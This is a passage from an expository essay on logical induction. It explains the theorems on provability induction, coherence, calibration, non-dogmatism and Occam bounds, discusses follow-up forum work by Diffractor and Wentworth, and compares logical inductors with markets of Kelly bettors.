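Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share the first time this happens, waits until the deductive process proves that sentence, and then looks for another opportunity. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and it gains at least 5 cents each time. Checking whether a proof has appeared may take a long time, but the trader can spread the work over many days because it loses no money by waiting.

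Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many correct formulas without proofs, and Hardy tried to prove them. After enough had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust a new formula before proving it.

The theorem concerns the price of the nth sentence on day n, but it can also be used to cover several sentences a day. Splitting a sequence into its odd-numbered and even-numbered members and applying the theorem to each half covers two sentences a day, and the same method works for any polynomial number. A related theorem ensures that, for large n, the price of φₙ remains close to 1 on every day from day n onwards.

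For each n, exactly one of the sentences "the output on n is 0", "the output on n is 1" and "the output on n is 2" is true, and only that one is a theorem. Provability induction therefore doesn't apply to them separately, but the sum of their prices on day n still tends to 1. If the sum kept rising above 1.05, a trader could sell one share of each, collect more than $1.05, and pay out exactly $1. If it kept falling below 0.95, the trader could buy one share of each for less than $0.95 and collect exactly $1.

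The same reasoning extends to every linear relation between truth values that a polynomial-time program can list. Consider combinations of the form

Aₙ = c + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + ... + aₖφₖ,

where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The sentences and coefficients can change with n, provided that the total size of the coefficients stays bounded. We can work out the value of Aₙ in a particular world, or put prices in place of the truth values. The *lower limit* of a sequence is the lowest level that it keeps coming back to, or keeps approaching. The theorem of *affine coherence* puts three lower limits in order:

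lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world ≤ value at the limiting prices ≤ value at the prices on day n.

The matching inequalities hold for upper limits, with the order reversed. So if Aₙ has the same value in every consistent world, its value at the prices on day n must tend to that value. For example, suppose a long list of sentences is divided into groups of seven, and exactly three sentences in each group are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The prices in each group will eventually add up to about 3, even while the individual prices are still poor estimates.

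The middle term also constrains the prices of undecidable sentences. If the limiting prices of a listed sequence of undecidable sentences all lie between 0.3 and 0.4, then for large n the price of the nth sentence on day n must be in that range or very close to it.

### Hard digits of pi, and calibration

These results don't explain why a hard-to-compute digit of π should have a 10% chance of being a 7. The prices of its ten possible values would still add up to a dollar if one cost a dollar and the others nothing.

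Garrabrant and colleagues handle this with a definition of apparent randomness. Their example is the digit of π at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential function. The definition uses rules that give each sentence in a sequence a weight from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to infinity. Each rule must run in polynomial time and may use the market's prices only through the kind of continuous formula that traders use. A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences tends to p under every such rule. This means that no efficient method can pick out sentences that are true more often than the rest.

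If a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of its nth sentence on day n tends to p. Otherwise a trader could profit from the gap, as in the earlier example of sevens priced at 0.30. If the trader bought only when the price was below 9 cents, about a tenth of its shares would still pay a dollar, because selecting sentences by that price limit is a permitted rule. The trader would also have to limit how many unsettled shares it held at once, to keep its possible losses bounded. The price of "this digit is a 7" therefore approaches 10 cents, if the digits are hard to predict. Each price later goes to 0 or 1, when the deductive process settles the digit.

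A similar theorem concerns *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the sentences priced near 0.80 turn out to be true. A logical inductor is calibrated wherever the frequency of true sentences converges, but that frequency might not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each group has its own hard-to-compute digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The right price for each sentence is 0.50. But if the first two groups are false and the third is true, 100 of the first 111 sentences are true, or about 90%. If the fourth group is false, this falls to 100 out of 1,111, or 9%. The reasoner looks badly calibrated on most days despite having the right prices. Here the theorem guarantees only that the gap between the average price and the frequency of true sentences keeps returning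 to near zero.

The theorems on frequency and calibration all assume that the sentences are decidable. In these theorems, a sentence counts as true if the theory proves it, which gives no way to score an undecidable sentence, so we can't use them to show that a price of 0.30 for one is too high or too low.

### What can go wrong on a particular day

A logical inductor's credences are sharp from the first day, because every sentence has exactly one price, but they do not have to be coherent on any given day.

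Garrabrant and colleagues show that if you take a logical inductor and change the price of every sentence to 0 on day 23 only, the result is still a logical inductor. Suppose some trader could exploit the altered market. A second trader could then copy its orders on every other day, make no trades on day 23, and treat all the prices for day 23 as 0 in its formulas. Skipping one day's trades changes net worth by only a limited amount, so the second trader would exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor. The same argument works for any finite number of days with altered prices.

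The criterion also allows smaller mistakes. Suppose one day φ costs 0.01 while "φ and ψ" costs 0.12. These prices are incoherent because "φ and ψ" implies φ. A trader can sell a share of "φ and ψ", buy one of φ, and keep the 11-cent difference in every plausible world. The criterion only requires the gap to close eventually, both for this pair of sentences and along any sequence of such pairs that a polynomial-time program can list.

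LIA's prices are incoherent every day. It gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many sentences of the form "φ or not-φ" have a price of 0 even though they are true in every plausible world. This doesn't let any polynomial-time trader exploit LIA, because MarketMaker has to find suitable prices for every sentence that a trader in the firm orders.

### Measuring the incoherence of a finite set of prices

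The incoherence of a day's prices can be measured by the most a trader could be certain of gaining on a finite set of sentences if its purchases and sales came to at most one share in total. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this measure to test whether a language model's credences are coherent. For example, if φ and not-φ both cost 0.60, the trader sells half a share of each. It receives 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever sentence is true, for a gain of 10 cents.

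This gain also measures how far the prices are from being coherent. The nearest coherent prices are 0.50 and 0.50, and each actual price differs from these by 0.10. In general,

largest guaranteed gain = smallest possible value of the largest change to any one price that would make the prices coherent.

In the earlier example, where φ costs 0.01 and "φ and ψ" costs 0.12, both numbers are 0.055, because the smallest repair is to set both prices to 0.065. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof of the equality but credits the result to earlier work, including papers by Mark Schervish and colleagues (2002) and by Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger (2015).

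For any fixed finite set of sentences, this measure tends to 0 in a logical inductor. The limiting prices are coherent, so the incoherence on day n is at most the greatest distance between a price on day n and its limit. The measure is much less useful for the whole language at once, because LIA always prices some sentence of the form "φ or not-φ" at 0. A trader who buys one share of that sentence is certain to gain a dollar, the largest gain possible.

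Calculating the measure can also be hard. As Dragonevskiy notes, checking whether a finite set of prices is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. If the trader may bet on only a small fixed number of sentences at a time, the check takes polynomial time but can miss incoherence. For example, suppose exactly one of three sentences is true and each costs 0.40. Any two of these prices are coherent, because they add up to only 0.80. All three add up to 1.20, so only a trader who bets on all three can guarantee a profit.

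### Why no program can predict when the prices become good

For every theorem and every ε, there is a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the theory can describe all computable functions, as PA can, no program can calculate this day, or even a later one, for every theorem and ε.

Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence φ and a number ε, it would return a day f(φ, ε) with the guarantee that, if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. We could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at the same time:

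- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds, and the guarantee ensures that the search through the prices never does. If φ is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but a logical inductor's limiting price for φ is below 1. So for some large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, and the search through the prices succeeds. Running both searches would always tell us whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence of such a theory, so f can't exist.

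This limitation applies to every logical inductor, however much computing power it uses each day. A price of 0.99 might belong to a theorem whose price is converging to 1, or to a sentence that the theory will later refute, and there is no general way to calculate how long to wait before trusting the price.

For LIA in particular, a program can compute a limit on how much each trader can win. The trader who profits from swings gains at least 10 cents whenever a price goes from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. The program can therefore calculate a maximum number of such swings for a given sentence, though not when the last one will happen. This maximum will usually be enormous.

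### Why the limiting prices are not themselves a logical inductor

The prices improve as they approach their limits, but no program could post the limiting prices from the first day, because a program that could calculate them to any desired precision could also decide which sentences are theorems. Even if we were given the limiting prices and posted them every day, some trader would exploit the market. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post from no later than April 2018 by a writer using the name Diffractor, shows that this is true of any market whose prices never change.

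The argument uses a branching tree of undecidable sentences. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which is true, and the theory leaves open which one. For example, each sentence at level m might describe a different possibility for the first m digits of an unspecified infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

The trader goes through the tree one sentence a day. Each day it sells the previous day's shares and spends a dollar on the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it can never lose more than a dollar. The prices at each level add up to 1, so at least one of the 1,024 sentences at level 10 costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, it can buy at least 1,024 shares. These are worth at least $1,024 in a world where the sentence is true, and the theory never rules out such worlds. At level 20, the trader can hold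 shares worth more than a million dollars in some plausible world. Its plausible net worth has a lower bound of −1 and no upper bound, so it exploits the market.

If the prices can change, the trader loses this protection. The price of a sentence might fall before the trader sells its shares, and such losses can add up without limit.

For PA, Diffractor built the tree from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. A commenter on the post pointed out that some of these statements imply others, so some branches are impossible, and suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

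The result is less damaging to the limiting prices than it may sound. They are coherent, so no trader can make a guaranteed profit from them. Judged by those same prices, buying 1,024 shares for a dollar is a fair bet with a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning. The trader counts as exploiting the market only because the definition considers its net worth in the best plausible world, however improbable that world is. Diffractor concluded that the criterion may be too strong, and suggested two ways to weaken it:

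- Count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which they are unbounded have a positive probability.
- Require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, instead of merely reaching higher and higher peaks between losses.

The same comment argued that constant prices would still fail under the requirement that net worth tend to infinity. A trader could look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... such that "φ₁ and φ₂ and ... and φₙ" costs at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, then buy and hold one share of each conjunction. The total cost is at most a dollar, but if all the sentences are true, every share pays a dollar and the trader's wealth grows without bound. If it chose a sentence badly, it could sell the affected shares at the price it paid. The comment only sketches this argument and doesn't show how to make the orders continuous, though it calls that step routine.

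The original criterion also has a defense, but so far it is known only from forum comments about unpublished work, most of which they credit to Sam Eisenstat. According to these comments, a weaker criterion allows constant prices, including the limit of a logical inductor. It counts a trader as exploiting the market only if the trader "actually" makes the money. The comments don't define this precisely, but if the objection about conjunctions is correct, it must require more than a net worth that tends to infinity in some world.

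The comments also report that the two criteria agree in the cases that matter most. The claim appears in two versions, one covering any method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every possible deductive process, and another covering any logical inductor that a program can compute. If a result like this holds, switching to the weaker criterion would let the limiting prices count as a logical inductor and barely change which algorithms qualify.

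## In what sense do many traders become one believer?

A logical inductor assigns one price to each sentence, even when its traders push that price in opposite directions. A *subagent* is a part of a mind that we treat as an agent in its own right. Whether the existence theorem shows that a population of subagents can hold one sharp belief state depends on what we require of a subagent and on who sets the prices.

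### What the theorem guarantees

For every deductive process, LIA computes daily prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The proof relies on four conditions:

- A share of φ is worth the same in a given world, whoever holds it.
- Each copy of a trader has a limited budget, and the weighted total of the budgets is finite.
- Orders vary continuously with prices.
- A central price-setter, MarketMaker, takes the other side of any orders that don't cancel out.

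In an ordinary market, every buyer needs a seller. LIA merges all its traders into one firm, which can buy shares that no trader is selling because MarketMaker takes the opposite position. The firm's net worth stays between −$2 and $1 in every plausible world, so MarketMaker always loses less than $1 and gains at most $2.

The traders' bets can be combined into one coherent set of probabilities in large part because the traders share the same payoffs. Two traders can bet against each other on φ, but they can't disagree about whether a share of "φ or ψ" pays when φ is true, or about what a dollar is worth. The theorem is therefore about combining bets, and it doesn't help with subagents who want different things.

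A market has one price per sentence by definition, so its prices would be sharp even if MarketMaker faced only one trader. Adding traders only makes the prices harder to exploit. The theorem shows that a single list of prices can resist exploitation by all these traders at once.

### Every logical inductor can be represented as a market

In the forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argues that the prices of any logical inductor, even one that worked nothing like LIA, are also the prices of some market containing every polynomial-time trader. He compares this to results in decision theory showing that any agent who meets certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

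The proof starts with one trader, T, who has a limited budget, and a sequence of prices that T does not exploit. It then adds a balancing trader who always places the opposite order, selling three shares of φ whenever T buys three. Their orders cancel at the given prices, so those prices clear the market.

So far, this would work for any prices, but the balancing trader also has to stay within a budget. In every world, it loses exactly what T gains, so its worst plausible world is T's best one. T's budget limits its losses, and since T doesn't exploit the prices, its gains are limited too. If that limit on gains is $40, a balancing trader with a budget of $41 can afford every trade, and Budgeter never has to shrink the trader's orders. But if T did exploit the prices, its gains would eventually exceed any limit, and the balancing trader would run out of money whatever its budget.

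Wentworth covers all polynomial-time traders by replacing T with the sum of their budgeted orders. He says this works for infinitely many traders if their total budget is finite. This step needs more care, because a limit on each trader's gains doesn't guarantee a limit on their sum. For example, if the kth budgeted trader could gain 4^k dollars, weighting its orders by 2^(−k) would still let it gain 2^k dollars, and these gains have no finite total.

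Smaller weights fix the problem. The kth trader's weight can be 2^(−k) divided by the trader's budget or largest possible gain, whichever is greater. All the traders together can then gain or lose at most a dollar. Such weights always exist, although there may be no way to compute them.

Conversely, if a market contains every polynomial-time trader and a balancing trader with a finite budget, the other traders' total gains can't exceed that budget. Because their total losses are also limited, none of them can gain without limit, so the prices satisfy the criterion.

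### What the representation leaves out

Wentworth concludes that logical inductors can differ only in the traders' budgets and in the choice of balancing trader. But the second choice allows almost any difference, because we define the balancing trader's orders using the prices we want to represent. For example, to represent the logical inductor that prices every sentence at 0 on day 23, we have to add a balancing trader who makes the same mistake. If the other traders order three shares of "1 + 1 = 2" that day, the balancing trader has to supply them for free and loses three dollars.

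The balancing trader also doesn't single out the given prices. If it places the opposite order at every possible price, every price clears the market. To fix this for a sentence with a target price of 0.63, the trader could order an additional 0.63 − p shares, where p is today's price. Leaving budget limits aside, total demand would then be zero only at 0.63. But the target price would have to be built into the trader in advance, so the market would not be a way of finding it.

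A commenter on the post noticed that LIA has one combined trader and nobody trading against it, and suggested that each trader's mirror image, which always places the opposite order, is also on the list and can balance it. This explanation is incomplete, because with equal weights and no budgets, each trader and its mirror image would cancel at every price, and MarketMaker would have no basis for choosing one price over another. In LIA they don't cancel exactly, because they have different positions on the list and because Budgeter restricts whichever one has lost too much money.

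Wentworth points out that a logical inductor can have a market's prices without running a market. So his result doesn't show that a reasoner with good credences must be made of subagents, just as representing someone as an expected utility maximizer doesn't show that they calculate utilities. He takes the result as a reason to try modelling agents as markets of subagents in many places where people now use utility functions.

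### A market whose traders have beliefs

The subagent reading fits an earlier, simpler market much better. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies bettors who each assign a definite probability to an event and follow the Kelly rule, which means they bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. A bettor who assigns probability q stakes a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of their wealth on the event if the price p is below q, and a fraction (p − q)/p against it if p is above q.

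Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that these bets balance when the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose Ann and Bob have $60 each, and Ann gives the event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.4. Their wealth is equal, so the price is the simple average, 0.60. Ann stakes half her money and buys 50 shares at 60 cents. Bob stakes a third of his and buys 50 shares against the event at 40 cents.

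| Bettor | Belief | Stake | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | $30 for | $80 | $30 |
| Bob | 0.4 | $20 against | $40 | $90 |

If the event happens, Ann has two thirds of the money and Bob has one third. Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers if we treat each bettor's share of the wealth as the probability that their belief is right. Ann starts at 1/2, and after the event her probability is 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, which is 2/3. In the next round, if both keep the same beliefs about a similar event, the price will be about 0.67. If the first event hadn't happened, it would be 0.50.

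Ann and Bob never change their minds, so the price moves only because money moves between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, even though no bettor's beliefs changed. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest bettors were then those with beliefs near 2/3. The distribution of wealth matched the credences of a single Bayesian who had initially considered every frequency equally likely and had seen the same 15 results.

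Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending this idea to every sentence of a formal language, but LIA differs from a Kelly market in important ways. The auctioneer in a Kelly market never makes or loses money, whereas MarketMaker can do both. Wealth in a Kelly market also moves between traders only when bets pay out. If Ann and Bob bet on a sentence that nobody ever settled, no money would change hands and the price would stay at 0.60. LIA doesn't have to wait for a payout, because Budgeter counts what each trader would lose in every world still plausible.

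### Do rules without beliefs count as subagents?

Ann and Bob have beliefs, but a trader in logical induction is just a rule for placing orders. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that this differs from most algorithms for combining expert advice, in which each expert makes its own predictions. A trader that profits from incoherent prices for φ and not-φ has no credence in φ and doesn't need any information about what φ means.

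Traders don't need goals either. The criterion tracks a trader's money, but the trader's program doesn't have to be designed to make any. The list includes traders that buy a share of some sentence every day, whatever the price, until their budgets run out.

One reply is that the list also includes traders who act as if they had beliefs. The trader in the earlier example who demands 2(0.8 − p) shares behaves much like someone with a credence of 0.8. Trading formulas can't express the exact Kelly rule, because it divides by numbers that can be close to zero, but a trader can follow a version that limits its orders at extreme prices. So LIA includes approximate Kelly bettors for any beliefs that a program can compute in polynomial time.

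The traders without beliefs also help make prices coherent. Suppose everyone has a belief of 0.6 in φ and also 0.6 in not-φ, and there is a separate Kelly market for each. Each price is an average of the traders' beliefs, so both will be 0.60, and the prices will be as incoherent as the beliefs. A trader with no opinion about φ can push the total towards 1 by selling both whenever they cost more than a dollar together.

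The construction is therefore a proof about subagents if a subagent needs only a rule of behaviour and a limited stake, but not if it must have beliefs and goals. Under the first definition, the result is in one way more surprising, because some of the parts that produce the belief state have no beliefs.

### A price that nobody believes

Neither Ann nor Bob has a credence of 0.60, so it isn't obvious that anyone believes the event is 60% likely. The price also depends on their attitude to risk, not just their beliefs and wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that bettors with constant absolute risk aversion produce a weighted geometric average instead. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs as before but were equally risk-averse in this sense, the price would be about 0.62.

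Still, the price can be more accurate than most of the beliefs behind it. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online sports prediction contest in which the simple average of all predictions beat 99.7% of the participants. They also prove a guarantee for Kelly markets. A forecaster who gave probability x to what happened receives a penalty of ln(1/x). Over any number of rounds, the market's total penalty exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the bettor's starting share of the wealth.

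This follows from the way wealth changes. A bettor's share after many rounds is

w × e^(market's penalty − bettor's penalty),

and nobody can own more than all the money. For Ann or Bob, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, even if an opponent chooses the results. LIA limits its traders' winnings in a similar way, since the limit for each copy is also inversely proportional to its starting weight.

A better reason to treat a logical inductor's prices as the beliefs of one reasoner is that they include accurate beliefs about the prices themselves. If the theory can describe computer programs, it can express sentences such as "on day n, the price of φ is above 0.70". Suppose the price of φ that day is 0.62 and this sentence costs 40 cents. A trader can read the price of φ and sell the sentence, which the deductive process will eventually refute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices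 of such sentences tend to 1 when they are true and to 0 when they are false, as long as the price of φ isn't too close to the threshold. If the sentence is instead "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.80", its price on day n tends to 0.80.

The prices also fit together over time. For any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches, as n grows, the market's expectation that day of the sentence's price on a chosen later day. Roughly, if the expected later price were higher, a trader could profit by buying now. People who know that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already be convinced, and a logical inductor eventually meets a similar standard.

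The whole list of prices has these properties, but no single trader needs to have them. Beliefs usually guide actions too, though, and a logical inductor makes no decisions beyond posting its prices, so something else would have to use those prices to choose actions.

### Who finds the price?

In the construction's two-trader example, one trader buys φ below 80 cents and the other sells it above 30 cents. If they met in private, both would accept a price of 40 or 70 cents, and the outcome might depend on who bargained better. MarketMaker instead searches for the price, near 63 cents, at which their orders roughly cancel.

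The proof shows that a suitable price exists, but not that traders left to themselves would ever reach it. That gap matters if we want to know how a divided mind could come to hold one set of beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues leave it open too, because they assume that the market is already at a price where the bets balance. A mind that worked like LIA would need a component that could read every subagent's complete strategy and set one price for all of them, so part of the mind's unity would come from a component that was never divided.

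### Agreeing on a price without agreeing

Ann and Bob trade at 0.60 because they disagree about the event, and they disagree just as much after trading. Each holds 50 shares that pay only if the other loses. The clearing price is the price at which their orders balance, and neither of them has to accept it as a probability.

Bettors can give the price some weight in their own judgment. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting half of what the Kelly rule recommends is equivalent to betting the full amount with a belief halfway between one's own and the market price. If Ann bet half and Bob bet the full amount, the price would fall to about 0.53, and Ann would bet as if her belief were about 0.67.

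A Kelly market needs at least one bettor who doesn't simply accept its price. If everyone did, nobody would bet, and the price would have no beliefs to average. When a bet is settled, whoever was closer to the truth gains money and so has more influence over the next price. But an undecidable sentence is never proved or disproved, so opposing bets on it can stay open forever.

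## What price does an undecidable sentence settle at?

The price of an undecidable sentence converges like any other, even though bets on it never pay out. The limiting price depends on what the theory can prove:

| What the theory does with φ | Limiting price of φ |
|---|---|
| proves it | 1 |
| refutes it | 0 |
| neither proves nor refutes it | strictly between 0 and 1 |

Coherence implies the first two rows but not the third, since it would allow a price of 0 or 1 for "PA is consistent". Garrabrant and colleagues prove the third row as a separate theorem, which they call *non-dogmatism*.

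Traders can gain from undecidable sentences without a payout, because the criterion is based on what their shares are worth in plausible worlds. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither proves nor refutes either sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, even though PA will never settle which sentence is true.

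### Why the price cannot settle at 0 or 1

Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence φ tended to 0. A trader with one dollar could set aside 50 cents to buy a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents for another share when it falls below 1/4, 12.5 cents for a third when it falls below 1/8, and so on. The price eventually falls below each level, so the number of shares grows without limit. The total cost never reaches a dollar, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

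After ten purchases, the trader is more than $9 ahead in any world where φ is true and less than $1 behind in any world where φ is false. After a thousand, it is more than $999 ahead if φ is true and still less than $1 behind if φ is false.

Since the theory doesn't refute φ, the deductive process never rules out every world where φ is true, so on every day at least one plausible world values each share at a dollar. The trader's plausible net worth therefore has a lower bound but no upper bound, and the trader exploits the market. If the theory did refute φ, the deductive process would rule out all of these worlds on some day, when the trader had made only finitely many purchases, so its plausible net worth would have an upper bound. This is why the price of a refutable sentence can go to 0.

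The same trader can buy not-φ, so the price of not-φ can't tend to 0 either. The two limiting prices add up to 1, so the price of φ can't tend to 1. (As usual, the full proof replaces the sudden purchases with orders that grow smoothly as the price falls.)

This trader is never paid, and its gains exist only in worlds that the proofs don't rule out. Diffractor proposed ignoring unbounded gains in worlds with no probability. Under that proposal, this proof would fail, because if the price of φ converged to 0, the worlds where φ is true would have a total probability of 0.

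Non-dogmatism is also weaker than Cromwell's law, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the rule that one should never assign 0 or 1 except to logical truths and falsehoods. The reason for the rule is that Bayes' theorem can never move a credence away from those values. A logical inductor can break the rule on any finite number of days, as in the example where every price is 0 on day 23. Its prices can recover from such mistakes, and the theorem guarantees only that they don't settle at 0 or 1 without a proof.

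### All the axioms of ZFC together

Infinitely many sentences can each have a positive price even though the probability that all of them are true is zero. ZFC, for example, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose the base theory is only first-order logic, with no axioms about ∈, the symbol for set membership. If each axiom of ZFC settled at 0.5 independently of the others, the first ten together would have a price of about 1 in 1,000, the first twenty about 1 in a million, and the probability of all of them would be zero. The reasoner would then be certain, without proof, that at least one axiom is false.

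Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger theorem, *uniform non-dogmatism*. Suppose a program can list sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and the theory is consistent with all of them together. Then there is a single ε above 0 such that

limiting price of φₙ ≥ ε for every n.

To apply this to ZFC, let φₙ be the conjunction of its first n axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting price of φₙ is at least ε for every n. The completions that contain every axiom of ZFC therefore have a total probability of at least ε.

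The proof uses a family of traders. Trader k buys shares of sentences on the list when they cost less than 1/(k + 1) dollars each, and stops when it has k + 1 shares in total, so it spends at most a dollar. For example, trader 999 buys up to 1,000 shares at less than a tenth of a cent each. If no ε worked, the list would contain sentences with limiting prices as low as we like, and every trader in the family would eventually reach its share limit. Since the sentences can all be true together, some plausible world always makes every share worth a dollar. In that world, trader k ends up at least k dollars ahead.

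None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each can gain only a limited amount. But a single trader can combine scaled-down copies of them:

- a half-size copy of trader 2
- a quarter-size copy of trader 8
- an eighth-size copy of trader 24
- in general, a copy of trader j × 2^j at 2^(−j) of its full size.

The copies can lose at most a dollar in total. The jth copy gains at least j dollars in some plausible world, so the combined trader is at least j − 1 dollars ahead in that world. This holds for every j, so the combined trader exploits the market.

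Uniform non-dogmatism matters when a reasoner adopts new axioms. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added, provided the larger theory is consistent. The same is true if one adds an axiom each day from an endless list generated by a polynomial-time program. We could therefore start with a logical inductor over bare logic and obtain one for PA by conditioning on PA's axioms. Without uniform non-dogmatism, the prices of the growing conjunctions of axioms could tend to 0. We would then be dividing by ever smaller numbers, and small pricing errors could cause large errors in the conditional prices.

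### How simplicity limits the price

Non-dogmatism doesn't tell us how far from 0 or 1 the price must stay. The *Occam bounds* give a limit that depends on how simple the sentence is. If the theory doesn't refute φ, then

limiting price of φ ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

and if the theory doesn't prove φ, then

limiting price of φ ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

Here κ(φ) is the *prefix complexity* of φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The positive constant C is the same for every sentence but depends on the logical inductor and the programming language. A sentence that needs ten more bits than another has a minimum price 1,024 times lower.

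The proof uses another family of traders, but now each trader divides its dollar among all sentences, with more for simpler ones. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of φ when the price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. These amounts add up to at most a dollar over all sentences, because no program is allowed to be the beginning of another. No program can calculate κ(φ) for every sentence, but a trader can keep running programs and use the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs φ. This length is never less than κ(φ), so the trader still spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ.

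A program that outputs φ needs only a few extra bits to output not-φ, so the two sentences have almost the same minimum price. These bounds therefore don't imply that simple sentences are likely to be true, and they allow a wide range of limiting prices.

The bounds also get weaker further down a list of sentences. A program that outputs the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC has to specify n, which takes more bits as n grows. The Occam minimum for these conjunctions therefore falls towards 0, while uniform non-dogmatism keeps their prices above a fixed ε.

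### Symbols that the theory says nothing about

An undecidable sentence can be about something outside mathematics. Suppose we add a symbol b to the language to stand for the answer to some yes/no question, and no axiom of the theory mentions b. The theory can prove neither b nor not-b, so the price of b settles strictly between 0 and 1.

A reasoner could use an endless list of such symbols, b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, to record a series of observations, such as whether it rained each day. Each finite record is then a sentence, so the string 011 corresponds to "not-b₁ and b₂ and b₃".

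Garrabrant and colleagues compare the prices of these strings with the *universal semimeasure*, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The universal semimeasure M gives each string the probability that a general-purpose computer, running a program made of random bits, produces output that begins with that string. It gives higher probabilities to strings that short programs can produce, and it predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a constant amount of error. It is called a *semi*measure because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1.

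The theorem says that a logical inductor's limiting prices *dominate* M. This means that there is a positive constant C such that, for every finite string,

limiting price of the string ≥ C × M(string).

If some 12-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives a record of n "no" answers in a row a probability of at least 2^(−12), or 1/4,096, however large n is. The limiting price of the record is therefore at least C/4,096. A reasoner who treated every answer as an independent coin toss would give the record a probability of 2^(−n), which tends to 0 as n grows.

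This makes the reasoner learn from experience. The prices of longer and longer runs of "no" can only fall, but they can't approach 0, so the ratio of each price to the one before it tends to 1. This ratio is the conditional price of one more "no" given the run so far. Someone who conditions the limiting prices on a long enough run of "no" answers will therefore be almost certain that the next answer is also "no".

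The proof again depends on worlds that stay plausible. A trader buys shares in strings whose prices are low compared with the probabilities M assigns them. If the average value of its shares under M is high, some sequence of answers makes them worth at least that average. The theory places no constraints on the symbols, so it never rules that sequence out.

M doesn't dominate the limiting prices in return. An infinite string can encode a completion of PA, with one bit for each sentence. Because of uniform non-dogmatism, the limiting prices give the set of all such strings a positive probability, but M gives it probability 0. If M gave it a positive probability, a program could use increasingly accurate lower estimates of M to compute a completion of PA, which is impossible.

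### What the market says about the consistency of PA

Let Con(m) be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with m or fewer symbols". Assuming PA is consistent, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f,

price of Con(f(n)) on day n tends to 1.

The function can grow as fast as the Ackermann function or faster. Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, because one could in principle check every possible proof up to the given length. So provability induction applies even when the check would take longer than the age of the universe.

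"PA is consistent" is the sentence "for every m, Con(m)". PA neither proves nor refutes it, so its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1, even though the price of every instance Con(m) converges to 1. The limits differ because some completions of PA include "PA is inconsistent". In a model of such a completion, some object fits PA's definition of a proof of a contradiction, but its length is a *nonstandard number*, larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary whole number. Checking proofs of ordinary lengths can never rule it out.

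Suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" settles at 0.20. Let Con(m) be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction with m or fewer symbols." For each particular m, the price of Con(m) settles at 1. So the price of "PA is inconsistent, but every proof of a contradiction has more than m symbols" also settles at 0.20, whether m is a hundred or 10^100. The whole 20% therefore belongs to worlds where every proof of a contradiction is longer than any length we could name.

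A trader designed by someone who is sure that PA is consistent can't correct this price by selling. Each share it sells for 20 cents loses it 80 cents in the worlds where PA is inconsistent, and some of these worlds always remain plausible. After 1,000 sales, it is down $800 in such a world. If it keeps selling, its losses there grow without limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

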